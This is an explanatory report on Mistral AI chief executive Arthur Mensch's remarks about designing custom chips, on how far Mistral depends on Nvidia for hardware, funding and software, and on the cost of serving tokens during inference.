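# Arthur Mensch on Custom AI Chips and Mistral's Dependence on Nvidia

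## What Arthur Mensch said about chips in May 2026

In an interview CNBC published on 28 May 2026, Mistral AI's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that Mistral relies on Nvidia for now and that owning its chips "should come at some point". Mistral is a French company that develops large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, and sells access to them to businesses and governments. It runs these models on chips from Nvidia, the American company that leads the market for AI hardware. Google, Amazon and other large technology firms also design their own AI chips.

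The exchange takes up about a minute and a half of a 46-minute conversation in Paris with Arjun Kharpal, who hosts the CNBC podcast *The Tech Download*. After eighteen minutes on data centres and Europe's dependence on American technology, Kharpal ended his questions on infrastructure by asking how much work Mistral was putting into designing its own ASICs. He named Google, Amazon and Microsoft as companies that had done so. An ASIC (application-specific integrated circuit), or custom chip, is designed for one company's workload or one kind of workload.

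In the CEOInterviews.AI transcript *Can Europe Build an AI Champion?* (2026), Mensch said of custom chips, "we don't do it yet". He called the idea interesting and said Mistral was not ruling it out, because a custom chip can meaningfully lower the cost of "deploying tokens", the pieces of text that a language model reads and produces. He said chip design could still be improved, though the remaining gains were not easy ones.

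He then said that Mistral works with a few companies that build custom chips and "do much better job than we do". These companies try to make Mistral's models work on their hardware, while Mistral concentrates on making the models, operating the chips and turning the models into something useful for enterprises. At the end he said, "Owning the chips may come I think it should come at some point", which news outlets picked up. He also called Nvidia "a great partner to us" and said that Mistral was testing "a few things here and there".

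Kharpal then suggested that self-designed chips were only in a research phase, to see how they worked with Mistral's models, and were not running in its data centres. The freely readable transcript stops there. Mensch's answer requires a sign-in, so this report does not use it. The suggestion was also muddled. By Mensch's account a minute earlier, Mistral had no self-designed chips to test, and the hardware that people were adapting to its models came from other firms. A plain "yes" could therefore have referred to self-designed chips or to other firms' hardware.

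### The company

Mensch founded Mistral in 2023 with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix. Mensch and Lample had studied together at the École Polytechnique, and Lacroix at the École Normale Supérieure, according to École Polytechnique's *Mistral, an AI gem co-founded by two X graduates, doubles its valuation* (2025). Orrick (2026), the law firm that has advised Mistral from the start, puts its first funding round in June 2023 at €105 million. In September 2025 the Dutch company ASML, whose machines print the circuits on advanced chips, led a €1.7 billion round that valued Mistral at €11.7 billion. A year later Samsung Electronics, PSG Equity and an EU-backed fund led a €3 billion round that valued it at around €21 billion.

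Nvidia is also a shareholder in Mistral. The French Tech Journal's *Mistral AI Raises €3 Billion at €21 Billion Valuation* (2026) lists it among the existing investors who put in more money that September. When Mensch praised Nvidia in May, it was both his company's main supplier and a part-owner, which is some reason not to read much into the compliment.

Mistral is small compared with the companies that design their own chips. DigitalToday, a South Korean technology outlet, reported alongside the chip remarks that Mistral took in about €200 million in 2025 and was aiming for €1 billion in 2026. In September Mistral's chief financial officer, Johan Bergqvist, told Reuters that he expected annual recurring revenue to reach $1 billion by the end of 2026. That target is easier to meet, because recurring revenue of this kind projects the current rate of sales over twelve months, and $1 billion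 was then worth about €860 million. In *French AI company Mistral hits $24 billion valuation in funding round*, Landauro and Howcroft compare Mistral's valuation with that of its American rival Anthropic, which at $965 billion is about forty times as high.

Most of Mistral's models are "open-weight", meaning that the company publishes the trained parameters and customers can download a model, adapt it and run it on their own machines. Mistral AI's *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* (2026) says that most customers use its models in their own data centres and cloud environments. The others have Mistral run the models for them, a business that Mensch described to Kharpal as turning electrons into tokens. This limits the benefit of a custom chip, which would lower the cost of the tokens Mistral serves from its own data centres but would not help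 a customer who runs the same model on Nvidia hardware in its own building.

### Tokens, chips and who makes them

When someone sends a request to a language model, software splits the text into tokens, each a word or part of one. The model processes these and writes its answer one token at a time. AI companies measure use in tokens and charge by them, as Kharpal explained, so the cost of producing a token matters to them as the cost of generating a kilowatt-hour matters to a power company. Running a trained model to answer requests is called inference. Training is the earlier stage, which sets the model's parameters from large amounts of data. "Deploying tokens" is not a standard expression, but Mensch almost certainly meant inference.

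Both stages consist largely of enormous numbers of multiplications, many of which can run at the same time. Graphics processing units (GPUs), first developed to draw images on screens, do this well. A GPU is programmable and its maker sells it to any buyer, so it has to handle many kinds of work. The designers of a custom chip can leave out circuits that their own workload never uses and devote the space and electricity to those it does. This makes the chip less flexible, so it may fit the models less well if they change. Nvidia recovers the cost of a design from thousands of buyers, while a company with a private chip has to recover it from its own use. Both kinds of chip are called accelerators.

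An accelerator also needs fast memory, because it has to fetch the model's parameters again for each new token, and the speed of that transfer often limits how fast it can generate text. The usual solution is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips placed right beside the accelerator. Samsung and SK Hynix, both South Korean companies, are leading suppliers.

Most companies that design accelerators don't manufacture them. They send the finished design to a foundry, a company that makes chips for others. The largest foundry is Taiwan's TSMC. Samsung makes both chips for others and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and in October 2025 NVIDIA (2025) described their collaboration as extending from HBM to foundry services. So if Mistral "owned" its chips, it would own a design, as Nvidia does, and would still have to buy the manufacturing and the memory.

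### How much Mensch committed himself to

In his answer, Mensch said without qualification that Mistral does not design chips, that outside designers are adapting their hardware to its models, and that it relies on Nvidia. He was equally definite about the technology, saying that a custom chip can make tokens cheaper, but he gave no figure beyond "a meaningful extent".

Mensch was much less definite about the future. "May come" expresses a possibility. "I think it should come" is stronger, but it could mean either that Mistral ought to own its chips or that he expects it will. "At some point" gives no date. Even "not ruling it out" may not have been his own choice of words. In the transcript he says "No, we're not ruling it out", and the "No" reads like a reply to an interjection from Kharpal that the transcriber missed. The transcript, which calls Kharpal "Arin", is not accurate enough to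 settle this.

"Owning" is also vague. Mistral already buys the Nvidia chips for its French data centre, so Mensch must have meant more than owning the hardware. Kharpal had asked about design, so the natural reading is that Mensch meant a chip Mistral designs itself. But Mistral could also buy a start-up that has made a chip, or commission one from a specialist and keep the rights, and his answer rules out neither. His remark that outside designers do a better job than Mistral would even be a reason to prefer those routes to hiring a large team of chip engineers.

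Mensch gave no date, budget or team size, and named no design partner or foundry. He also didn't say whether the chip would be for training or inference, though the saving he described, on tokens, applies to inference. Some of these omissions mean little, because Kharpal didn't ask for the details in that minute and a half and a chief executive has no reason to volunteer them on a podcast. But when Kharpal asked directly whether any work was going on, Mensch could have mentioned a small team or a feasibility study, and he talked about other companies' work instead.

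A large customer can also say publicly that it might one day make its own chips without committing to do so, and saying it gives its supplier a reason to keep prices reasonable. We don't know whether Mensch had this in mind, but it is another reason to treat his remark as a statement of direction, not a plan, until Mistral makes a commitment.

### From "may come" to "plans"

News outlets made the remark sound firmer than it was. DigitalToday wrote that Mistral was "considering" a chip design, which is fair, since Mensch called the idea interesting and declined to rule it out. Later in the article, however, it reported him as saying that the time will come when Mistral makes its own chips, and that it should. That paraphrase includes both senses of "should", prediction and obligation, and omits his "may" and "I think".

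The Indian broadcaster NDTV went further. Its article quotes the "may come" sentence correctly, but its opening line has Mistral "planning to explore the possibility" of designing chips, though Mensch had not mentioned a plan to explore anything. The headline, *This AI Startup, Backed By NVIDIA, Plans To Design Its Own Computer Chips*, turns this into a plan to design them. A summary box, which NDTV labels as AI-generated and reviewed by its newsroom, repeats that plan as fact. NDTV also presents the words "The company is not ruling it out" as a direct quotation from Mensch. In the transcript he says "we're", and the third person looks like a reporter's paraphrase that someone later mistook for speech.

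Coverage also often described Mistral as "exploring" chip design. Briefs' *Mistral Just Said It's Exploring Designing Its Own AI Chips* (2026), a newsletter item of 14 June, presented the interview as the first time Mensch had said so. The description is partly defensible, because he did say that Mistral was testing a few things. But the only activity he described in any detail was fitting Mistral's models to chips that other companies had designed. A company can do that for years without designing a chip, and may do it to avoid having to design one.

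### Lacroix's remark in June

Eleven days after CNBC published the interview, Timothée Lacroix, Mistral's co-founder and chief technology officer, spoke at a Fortune conference in Aspen, Colorado. Gerut (2026) reported on the panel for Fortune on 9 June in *‘Getting control where we can’*. Lacroix said it was a bit too early for Mistral to start thinking about designing its own Europe-based chip. He said Mistral would probably use "a great chip for transformers", the type of neural network behind nearly all large language models, if someone else designed one. He added that Mistral likes to talk to young European chip companies and help them, and that this is "always a longer game".

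Taken literally, Mensch and Lacroix contradict each other. Mensch said that owning chips should come, so he had evidently started thinking about it, but Lacroix, his technology chief, later said it was too early to start thinking about it. However, "start thinking" is Gerut's paraphrase, not a quotation, and people often say it is too early to think about something when they mean that nobody is working on it. Mensch, too, had said that Mistral was not working on it yet. The two men were also answering different questions. Kharpal asked Mensch about custom chips like Google's and Amazon's, and Mensch answered about cost. The Aspen panel was about "sovereign" AI, meaning AI that a country can run under its own control, and Lacroix thought a chip based in Europe was premature. Neither man gave a date, so their timetables do not conflict.

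Mensch put more emphasis on ownership than Lacroix did. Lacroix described Mistral as waiting for a good chip and buying it, while Mensch described buying from others as the current arrangement and owning a chip as the eventual goal. If an outside designer produced a much cheaper way to serve tokens, most of Mensch's stated reason for owning a chip would disappear, leaving only control. He told Kharpal that owning the infrastructure and the product is very important, and he may feel the same about chips, but he did not make that argument for them.

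Lacroix's remark contradicts the headlines. Mistral can hardly have been planning a chip in late May if the person who would presumably oversee the project thought in early June that it was too soon to consider one. His earlier comments also suggest this. In December 2025 he told DirectIndustry (2025) that a small buyer who orders 64 GPUs will not get them on time. He gave this as the reason for Mistral to build its own data centre, which makes it a bigger customer of the chip companies rather than a chip company itself.

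Mensch's own dealings with a chipmaker that spring were also about supply. At the beginning of April he visited Samsung's chip campus at Hwaseong and met the head of its semiconductor division. *Samsung, Mistral AI discuss cooperation in AI memory sector* (The Korea Times, 2026) cites unnamed industry sources who said that the two discussed chip supply chains and related technologies, and that Mistral was looking for a stable supply of semiconductors. PhoneArena (2026) specified high-bandwidth memory. The visit does not show whether Mistral wanted a chip of its own, because a company with that aim would need such memory, and a buyer of finished Nvidia systems would have just as much reason to worry about a shortage.

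### From June to December 2026

Neither man appears to have returned to the subject in public by early December 2026, though Mensch gave plenty of interviews on other matters. *'A cover for the negligence'* (Constantin, 2026) reported his interview with CNBC at the end of September about the American debate on AI safety. In October he told the French press that Mistral would catch up with its American rivals within months, a claim Journal du Net put in its title, *Arthur Mensch affirme que Mistral va rattraper les géants américains de l'IA* (2026).

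Mistral's statements about how it would spend money are more telling. In August it announced regional services, support for other developers' open models, and a coalition of large companies whose commitments over several years would help to pay for computing capacity in Europe, but it did not include chip design. The €3 billion round followed in September. Mensch told CNBC that the money would go towards infrastructure, including Mistral's own data centres, and "bigger and faster models", and he told the Financial Times that it would give Mistral about as much computing power as the Chinese AI laboratories have. The Paypers' *Mistral raises EUR 3 billion in funding* adds that Mistral will rent some of that capacity to others. Bergqvist, the finance chief, talked to Reuters about models and frontier research. A company with a chip programme that has just raised a record sum would have some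 reason to mention the programme, if only to attract engineers. However, companies do keep such projects quiet in their early stages, so the omission is evidence, but not proof, that Mistral had not started one by September.

Samsung, which took part in the round, will use Mistral's models in its own semiconductor engineering and manufacturing under a partnership announced on 9 September (Samsung, 2026). As a foundry and memory maker, Samsung could in principle manufacture a chip for Mistral, but in this partnership Mistral supplies the technology.

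## How far Mistral depends on Nvidia

Mistral's equipment is consistent with Mensch's remark that the company relies on Nvidia for now. *The frontier AI cloud*, the sales page for Mistral's computing business, lists three accelerators: the GB200, the GB300 and the B300. All three use Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. The GB models pair the GPU with Grace, a general-purpose processor that Nvidia also makes.

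Mistral has bought Nvidia's chips, ordered more, adapted software to them, taken Nvidia's money and developed models with its help. It could end some of these arrangements much faster than others, so listing them doesn't show how hard it would be for Mistral to leave Nvidia.

### The chips already installed

Mistral announced its own cloud, Mistral Compute, in June 2025, with a first phase of 18,000 units of Nvidia hardware. Accounts differ on what the unit is. In its main announcement, Nvidia promised 18,000 "Grace Blackwell systems", but in an article on France it wrote of 18,000 "Blackwell and Blackwell Ultra GPUs". The Decoder's *Mistral AI launches Mistral Compute to deliver private AI infrastructure* reports 18,000 chips in a data centre in Essonne, the department south of Paris that includes Bruyères-le-Châtel. A year later, Nvidia again called them "systems" and reported that the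 deployment was operational.

The 18,000 "systems" are almost certainly single GPUs, because the site at Bruyères-le-Châtel has 44 megawatts for computing equipment and only that reading fits. Nvidia sells these GPUs in racks of 72, and a rack draws roughly 130 kilowatts, or 1.8 kilowatts per GPU, so 18,000 GPUs would draw about 32 megawatts. If a system were the module that joins two GPUs to one Grace processor, Mistral would have 36,000 GPUs drawing about 65 megawatts. If it were a rack, Mistral would have 1.3 million GPUs drawing more than two gigawatts, over twice what it hopes to have in 2030.

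In March 2026 Mistral borrowed $830 million (€722 million) for chips at the same site. Laurent (2026), in *Mistral réunit 722 millions d’euros pour financer l’achat de 13 800 GPU*, reported that the money would buy 13,800 GB300s and bring the site to its 44 megawatts. These GPUs are probably part of the 18,000, so adding the two figures would count them twice. The GB300 is a Blackwell Ultra product, which Nvidia had included in the original count, and 31,800 GPUs would need about 57 megawatts, more than the site's 44. If the figures do overlap, some 4,200 of the 18,000 would be older GB200s. Nvidia's 2026 article calls all 18,000 GB200s, which contradicts both this reading and Nvidia's own 2025 description. Mistral has not said what share of the 44 megawatts the new chips take up, so the overlap remains an inference.

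The loan works out at about $60,000 per GPU, but the price may differ a good deal from that. Mistral did not disclose the terms. If it paid part of the bill from its own funds, the hardware cost more per GPU, and if the loan also covered processors, racks and network equipment, the GPU alone cost less. The figure excludes interest, electricity, staff and the building, which the French data centre company Eclairion constructed.

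Mistral can do little to undo this purchase and has little reason to try. It owes the banks the money whether or not it uses the GPUs. Once it has paid for them, it makes sense to run them as long as they earn more than they cost in electricity, space and upkeep. A cheaper new chip would therefore not replace them until its full cost, including the purchase, fell below the cost of running a GPU that Mistral already owns, which usually takes several years.

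### Sites and targets

Most of the capacity Mistral has promised does not exist yet. VentureBeat's *Mistral AI launches Vibe, expands into industrial AI* (2026) describes three sites that Lacroix presented at a company conference in May 2026.

| Site | Power | Purpose and state in May 2026 | Nvidia hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bruyères-le-Châtel, France | 40 MW (44 MW in Laurent) | Training models since early 2026 | GB200 and GB300 |
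| Les Ulis, France | 10 MW | Inference; due to open in the third quarter of 2026 | Not specified |
| Borlänge, Sweden | Not specified | Development planned through 2027 | Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell |

The Russian trade site ServerNews, in *Microsoft и Mistral обменяются моделями и ИИ-инфраструктурой в Европе* (2026), puts Mistral's investment in the Swedish data centre at €1.2 billion. Mistral aims for 200 megawatts across Europe by 2027 and one gigawatt by 2030. The two French sites total about 54 megawatts, roughly a quarter of the first target and a twentieth of the second.

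Mistral still has to buy about 95% of the computing power it wants for 2030, and it has not announced whose chips it will use for most of that. This is the best argument against treating its dependence on Nvidia as permanent. Mistral could in principle fill several hundred megawatts with another company's accelerators or its own, without scrapping any Nvidia GPUs.

Mistral borrowed €722 million for chips that use at most 44 megawatts, or at least €16 million per megawatt. At that rate, the chips for a gigawatt would cost at least €16 billion. VentureBeat puts the whole Mistral Compute investment at €4 billion, which is about enough for the 2027 target. To go beyond that, Mistral needs outside funding, and the funders may care which chips it buys.

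Nvidia is also helping to plan some of the new capacity. It is working with Mistral, the French public investment bank Bpifrance and the technology investor MGX on Campus AI, a network of data centres around a planned 1.4-gigawatt site in France. Because Nvidia is helping to develop the campus, the site will probably open with Nvidia chips rather than a competitor's.

### The agreement with Microsoft

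Mistral's largest known commitment to future Nvidia hardware came through a customer, Microsoft. On 21 July 2026 the two companies announced that Microsoft would use part of Mistral's expanded European capacity to develop AI and deliver its own cloud services. Microsoft (2026) called this a multibillion-dollar commitment. Mistral is adding thousands of Nvidia's Vera Rubin GPUs to its capacity.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Microsoft to fund Mistral’s European AI expansion in multibillion-dollar deal*, describes Microsoft as funding Mistral's GPUs without taking new shares, and suggests that the deal was carefully structured this way because competition officials in Brussels had earlier examined the relationship. The funding seems closer to rent than to a grant or a loan. Patience (2026), in *Microsoft and Mistral Expand Ties. Sovereignty, or Just Optionality?*, compares Microsoft to an anchor tenant,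 a large occupant whose lease makes a new building worth constructing. Mistral builds the capacity, Microsoft pays to use some of it, and Mistral can show the expected income to its lenders and investors.

The agreement appears to commit Mistral to Nvidia for the capacity Microsoft is renting. According to Patience, Microsoft described its commitment as tied to a specific hardware platform and generation, and as following the pace of Vera Rubin production, so Mistral could hardly deliver something else. Mistral also carries a risk it cannot control, because if Nvidia ships late, Microsoft presumably starts paying rent late.

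The companies have announced no such restriction outside that capacity. Their press release contains no promise that Mistral will use Nvidia chips at its other sites or buy the generation after Vera Rubin. Patience also reports that the deal is not a fixed multi-year contract, which limits how long it binds either side. The full contract could contain an exclusivity clause, but we have no sign of one. The agreement would be hard to undo during the life of the Vera Rubin machines, but should leave Mistral free to choose other chips after that.

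Microsoft, the tenant here, designs its own AI chips but still wanted Nvidia capacity in Europe. A cloud company rents computers to customers who bring their own programs, and most of those programs already run on Nvidia GPUs.

### Software

They do so largely because of CUDA, the set of programming tools that Nvidia introduced in 2007. CUDA includes an extension of the C++ programming language, a compiler that translates code into instructions for Nvidia's GPUs, and libraries of ready-made routines for common jobs, such as multiplying large tables of numbers or moving data between GPUs. Nvidia makes CUDA only for its own hardware.

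Most AI researchers never write CUDA code. They use PyTorch, an open-source framework that calls Nvidia's libraries on an Nvidia GPU and another maker's libraries on that maker's chip. Code that uses only the standard routines in these libraries is fairly easy to move to another chip. But those routines are often too slow for a new kind of model, so engineers write special ones in CUDA, which then have to be rewritten and tested for every other chip.

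Serving a model to many users requires another layer of software, which groups their requests, manages memory and spreads a large model over several GPUs. Nvidia's programs for this include Dynamo, which separates the two phases of inference. In prefill, the model processes the whole request at once, and in decode, it generates the answer token by token. The phases make different demands on a chip, so running them on different GPUs can be more efficient. Nvidia says this raises the performance of Mistral Large 3, a model with 675 billion parameters, on long texts.

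Mistral has also adapted the model files to Nvidia's hardware. At 8 bits per parameter, Large 3 takes up 675 gigabytes, more than the 640 gigabytes of memory in a common server with eight H100 GPUs. Mistral published a version in NVFP4, Nvidia's 4-bit number format, which cuts the size nearly in half. Mistral says this version runs efficiently on Blackwell racks and on a single server with eight H100s or eight of the older A100s.

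The design of the model also suits those racks. Large 3 is a "mixture of experts", a model made up of many sub-networks, only a few of which process any given token. The GPUs that hold the sub-networks have to exchange data constantly, and Nvidia credits NVLink, its fast connection between the GPUs in a rack, with making this efficient. Nvidia reports up to ten times the performance of its earlier H200, and more than five million tokens per second per megawatt with each user receiving 40 tokens per second. At that rate, one megawatt would serve 125,000 users at once. Both machines in the comparison are Nvidia's, so it doesn't show how another company's chip would perform. But some of the gain comes from software and tuning, and a competitor would have to do comparable work before its chip could be judged fairly.

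A Mistral model is a file of numbers and a description of the arithmetic to do with them, so in principle it can run on any hardware. But Mistral's *Deployment*, a page of its technical documentation, offers the open-weight models for "compatible hardware", which in practice means a chip for which someone has written and tested the software. One of the serving programs the page recommends, vLLM, supports chips from several makers, but the page's hardware examples, from a single RTX 4090 gaming card to four or more H100s, are all Nvidia's.

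Mistral went further when it announced its funding round in September 2026, claiming in *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* that its approach ensures customers are "never locked into a single vendor's roadmap, pricing or availability". This claim is fair for customers who download an open model and can choose where to run it, but much weaker for those who rent capacity from Mistral, because Mistral's own roadmap, prices and availability depend on what Nvidia releases, charges and can deliver.

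Mistral would find it easier to move inference off Nvidia's software than training. Moving one family of models to a chip with decent software probably takes a good team weeks or months, and Mensch said in May that outside chip companies were already doing this work on Mistral's models. A large training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks, and a small numerical fault or an unreliable connection can ruin it, so developers are reluctant to try unfamiliar hardware on their most expensive model. Mistral trained the whole Mistral 3 family, including Large 3, on Nvidia's Hopper GPUs and stayed with Nvidia for the next generation, Blackwell.

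### Nvidia's money

Nvidia probably constrains Mistral less as a shareholder than as a hardware supplier. It was one of seventeen existing shareholders that joined the three lead investors in the September 2026 round. The round also brought in the private equity firm Advent, funds and accounts managed by BlackRock, and the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg. Mistral's announcement does not give the size of any investor's stake, but in May VentureBeat described ASML as the largest shareholder. We have no evidence that Nvidia could block a chip project, and Samsung, as a foundry, might welcome one.

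Mistral can buy chips from other companies without removing Nvidia as a shareholder, which would be difficult. Nvidia still benefits from the investment, because Mistral will spend some of the money it raised from Nvidia and other investors on Nvidia's GPUs.

The bank loan matters more. The lenders are Bpifrance, BNP Paribas, Crédit Agricole CIB, HSBC, La Banque Postale, Natixis and Japan's MUFG. Mistral has to earn money to repay them, and it bought the GPUs at Bruyères-le-Châtel to do that. Repaying the loan does not oblige Mistral to buy more Nvidia chips, but if it moved work from those GPUs to another chip before the loan was repaid, it would be paying for both.

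### Joint work on models and products

The two companies also develop models together. They made Mistral NeMo, a small language model, and Mistral is a founding member of the Nemotron Coalition, which Nvidia formed to build an open base model that others can specialise. Nvidia also has its own open models, called Nemotron, so it is to some extent a competitor of Mistral as well as a supplier, shareholder and partner.

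Mistral could leave the coalition without much trouble, since members contribute data, tests and expertise to a shared model and Mistral continues to train its own models. The most important of these is Mistral Large 4, released in public preview in autumn 2026. Mistral says the model has about one trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for any one token, and that it trained the model on 3,800 Grace Blackwell GPUs in data centres it operates itself. That is about a fifth of the 18,000.

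Large 4 is the best model from outside the United States and China in independent tests by the evaluation company Artificial Analysis. But *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* (Downing, 2026) reports that its score of 38 puts it behind open models from Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek. Mistral has to catch up, and moving its training software to a new chip would take engineers away from improving its models.

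On 21 October 2026 Mistral announced a further collaboration with Nvidia on engineering software. Manufacturers test a wing or a car body by simulating its physics, which can take hours or weeks for each variant. Mistral trains models on the results of such simulations to predict the outcome in seconds. The companies plan to combine Large 4 and these physics models with Nvidia's CUDA-X (libraries built on CUDA), Warp (a tool for writing simulation programs in Python) and Omniverse (which handles three-dimensional scenes). They will also publish tests for AI agents that do engineering work, including the design of electronic circuits. Those tests concern products for industrial customers and do not indicate that Mistral is designing a chip.

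Nvidia's simulation software may become the hardest for Mistral to replace. Many companies have an interest in making language models run on their chips, and they share much of the work through open-source programs like vLLM. Far fewer people would rewrite a simulation pipeline that depends on Warp and CUDA-X. Mistral could still run a finished physics model on another accelerator, but it would have to replace the tools that produce the training data or keep some Nvidia GPUs to run them.

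### Whether the dependence helps or traps Mistral

Without Nvidia, there would arguably be no Mistral Compute. By its own account, Mistral approved the idea in April 2025, received its first racks in July, had them serving users in February 2026 and took on its first outside customers in March. Eleven months from decision to working cloud business is fast for a company of Mistral's size, and it was possible because Mistral bought a finished product with its software included. Using Nvidia GPUs also helped with the financing. They have many possible users and a resale market, so they are easier to borrow against and rent out than a chip that only one company knows how to use. Lacroix said at the May conference that computing capacity was getting scarcer. In such a market, it is useful to have a supplier with an interest in Mistral's success.

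The argument that Mistral is trapped rests on the combined effect of these commitments. It has to run its present GPUs for years to pay off the loan. Microsoft's money is tied to Vera Rubin. Mistral's engineers adapt each new model to the hardware they have, which makes the same hardware the easiest choice for the next purchase. Mensch told the conference that an AI provider needs "to own the full stack", but Mistral's stack runs on GPUs that Nvidia alone designs, prices and allocates. As long as Mistral has no tested alternative, it is in a poor position to bargain with Nvidia.

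The contracts and debts seem to be the lesser part of the problem, because they cover particular machines and eventually end. Customers' commitments to Mistral's future capacity also leave it some room to use other chips. *Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that five large companies have signed up for about five years with no early exit. But they have bought access to Mistral's range of computing products, and no one has announced that these must run on Nvidia chips.

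Demand for Nvidia hardware itself could last longer. Part of Mistral's business is renting out GPUs, and its sales page offers "high-performance NVIDIA GPUs in Europe" as a reason to choose it. Customers like Microsoft want to run their own software on these GPUs, so for this business Mistral would have to keep buying Nvidia chips even if it had a good one of its own. But customers who pay Mistral by the token send and receive text, and few of them know or care which chip processes it. To serve them, Mistral could replace Nvidia's GPUs with any accelerator that ran its models well enough and made the tokens cheaper.

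## What it costs to serve a token, and what a custom chip changes

The public evidence supports Mensch's claim that a custom chip can make tokens meaningfully cheaper, though not in every comparison. In September 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis published the first outside test of how well Ironwood serves an open model. Ironwood is the seventh generation of Google's custom AI chip, the TPU (tensor processing unit). *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026) put the cost per million tokens at $0.181 on Ironwood, which is 19% less than the $0.222 on Nvidia's B200 and 34% less than the $0.276 on its B300. But Nvidia's GPUs kept the lead when they used a 4-bit number format that Ironwood's circuits don't support.

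### Prefill and decode

Suppose a customer sends Mistral an 8,000-token contract and gets back a 1,000-token summary. The two phases of inference, prefill and decode, put very different loads on the chip.

In prefill, the chip processes all 8,000 tokens of the contract together. Each token is turned into a list of numbers, which passes through the model layer by layer. At each layer, the chip fetches the parameters, also called weights, from memory and multiplies every list by them. One fetch serves thousands of tokens, so the chip spends most of its time on arithmetic. It also saves some intermediate results for each token, known as keys and values, in a store called the KV cache, because the model needs them to process later tokens. Prefill ends when the model produces the first token of the summary.

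In decode, the chip produces the other 999 tokens one at a time, since each depends on the one before. For every token, it has to fetch the weights again, along with the KV cache. It does only about one multiplication and one addition per weight, so the arithmetic circuits spend most of the time waiting for data.

Engineers express the difference as the number of operations a chip performs for each byte it fetches. A chip's "ridge point" is its peak arithmetic speed divided by its memory bandwidth (how fast it can read memory). Memory bandwidth limits work with fewer operations per byte than this, and arithmetic speed limits work with more. Yuan and Long (2026), in *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips*, calculate a ridge point of 591 operations per byte for Nvidia's H100 and 584 for the B200. Decoding for one user with 8-bit weights takes about two operations per byte, so it uses at most about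 0.3% of an H100's peak arithmetic speed.

This mismatch has grown over time. In *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, Ma and Patterson (2026), who both work at Google, note that the 64-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, but their memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold. They describe prefill as similar to training, which GPUs and TPUs do well. They consider the usual design, with a great deal of arithmetic and several stacks of expensive memory, a poor fit for decode, which leaves room for a better chip.

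### The speed limit for one user

A chip can't finish a token before it has read the weights for it. For a single user, this gives an upper bound:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of active weights read per token

Active weights are the ones the model uses for a given token. If a model has 40 billion active weights of one byte each, the chip must read 40 gigabytes for each token. A B200 reads 8 terabytes per second, so it can produce at most 8,000 ÷ 40 = 200 tokens per second. Faster memory would raise this limit, but more arithmetic capacity would not. According to Jon Peddie Research's *Rubin makes inference a rack problem*, Nvidia's Rubin GPU reads up to 22 terabytes per second, which would allow up to 550 tokens per second.

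Mistral Large 4 has 49 billion active weights, so at one byte each, a B200's memory would limit it to 163 tokens per second. The whole model has about a trillion weights, which is too many for one GPU, so several GPUs have to hold parts of it and read them in parallel. This raises the limit but adds communication time.

Real speeds are often far below the bound. In tests of small models serving one user, *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) found that an H100 used only 27% of its memory bandwidth, while the much slower L4 used 81%. The H100 read the weights so quickly that the delay in launching each small piece of work took most of the time. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* describe a similar gap on a server with eight B200s running the model GLM-5. The bandwidth formula gives a limit for one user of about 3,000 tokens per second with 4-bit weights, or 1,500 with 8-bit weights.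 The best result with conventional software was 256 tokens per second. TileRT, a program that keeps the whole model running on the GPUs as one continuous job, reached 494 with 8-bit weights.

Software can also get around the bound. In speculative decoding, a small model predicts the next few tokens and the main model checks them all in one pass, discarding any that differ from its own predictions. The chip can then produce several tokens each time it reads the weights, and the extra arithmetic adds little time because the circuits that do it would otherwise be idle.

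### Sharing the weights among users

Serving one user at a time would be too expensive, so operators process many users' requests in a batch. The chip fetches each weight from memory once and uses it for the next token of every user in the batch. By Yuan and Long's figures, an H100 with 4-bit weights needs about 148 simultaneous users before arithmetic, rather than memory, limits its speed.

Batching makes tokens cheaper but slows their delivery to each user. In one configuration that SemiAnalysis measured, raising the speed for each user from about 25 to 260 tokens per second cut the total output of each GPU from about 5,900 to 200 tokens per second. A cost per token therefore means little unless the speed for each user is also given. A slow speed is enough for a person reading a chatbot's answer, but a faster, more expensive one may be worthwhile for a coding agent that has to write thousands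 of tokens before its user sees a result.

The users in a batch share the weights, but each has a KV cache of their own. This changes the bound:

total tokens per second ≤ users × memory bandwidth ÷ (bytes of weights + users × bytes of KV cache per user)

If every user of the 40-gigabyte model has a KV cache of 1 gigabyte, a chip with 8 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth can give one user 195 tokens per second. It can give 40 users 100 each, or 4,000 in total. Adding more users can't raise the total above 8,000, because the chip would end up spending nearly all its time reading caches. With caches of 4 gigabytes, the maximum is 2,000.

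The caches also fill the memory. Llama 2 7B, a small, older model, takes about 12.6 gibibytes, and *Prefill/Decode-Aware Evaluation of LLM Inference on Emerging AI Accelerators* (2026) puts the model's KV cache at 2 gibibytes for a 4,096-token conversation. The caches for seven such conversations need more memory than the model itself. Long documents and long chains of reasoning make the caches larger.

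Mixture-of-experts models are harder to batch. Each token uses only some of the model's sub-networks, called experts, so it needs fewer weights, which helps when serving a single user. But different users' tokens go to different experts, so the chip has to fetch more weights and uses each for fewer people. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open model, sends each token to 8 of 256 experts, so each expert receives on average 1/32 of the batch. Yuan and Long calculate that an H100 would need about 4,700 simultaneous users to keep its arithmetic units busy with R1, while a server with eight H100s has enough memory for the caches of only about 2,200.

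The remedy is to spread the experts over many GPUs, so that each GPU holds only a few of them and receives tokens from thousands of users. Yuan and Long put the cost of R1 at $21 per million output tokens on a single eight-GPU server with 16 users, and at $0.26 on a busy cluster of 96 GPUs. Their paper argues for a chip aimed at small installations, and the single-server figure depends on the small number of users. With a hundred users, the server's cost falls to $9.41 per million tokens, but each user gets only 6 tokens per second. Even so, the number of users affects the cost much more here than any plausible choice of chip.

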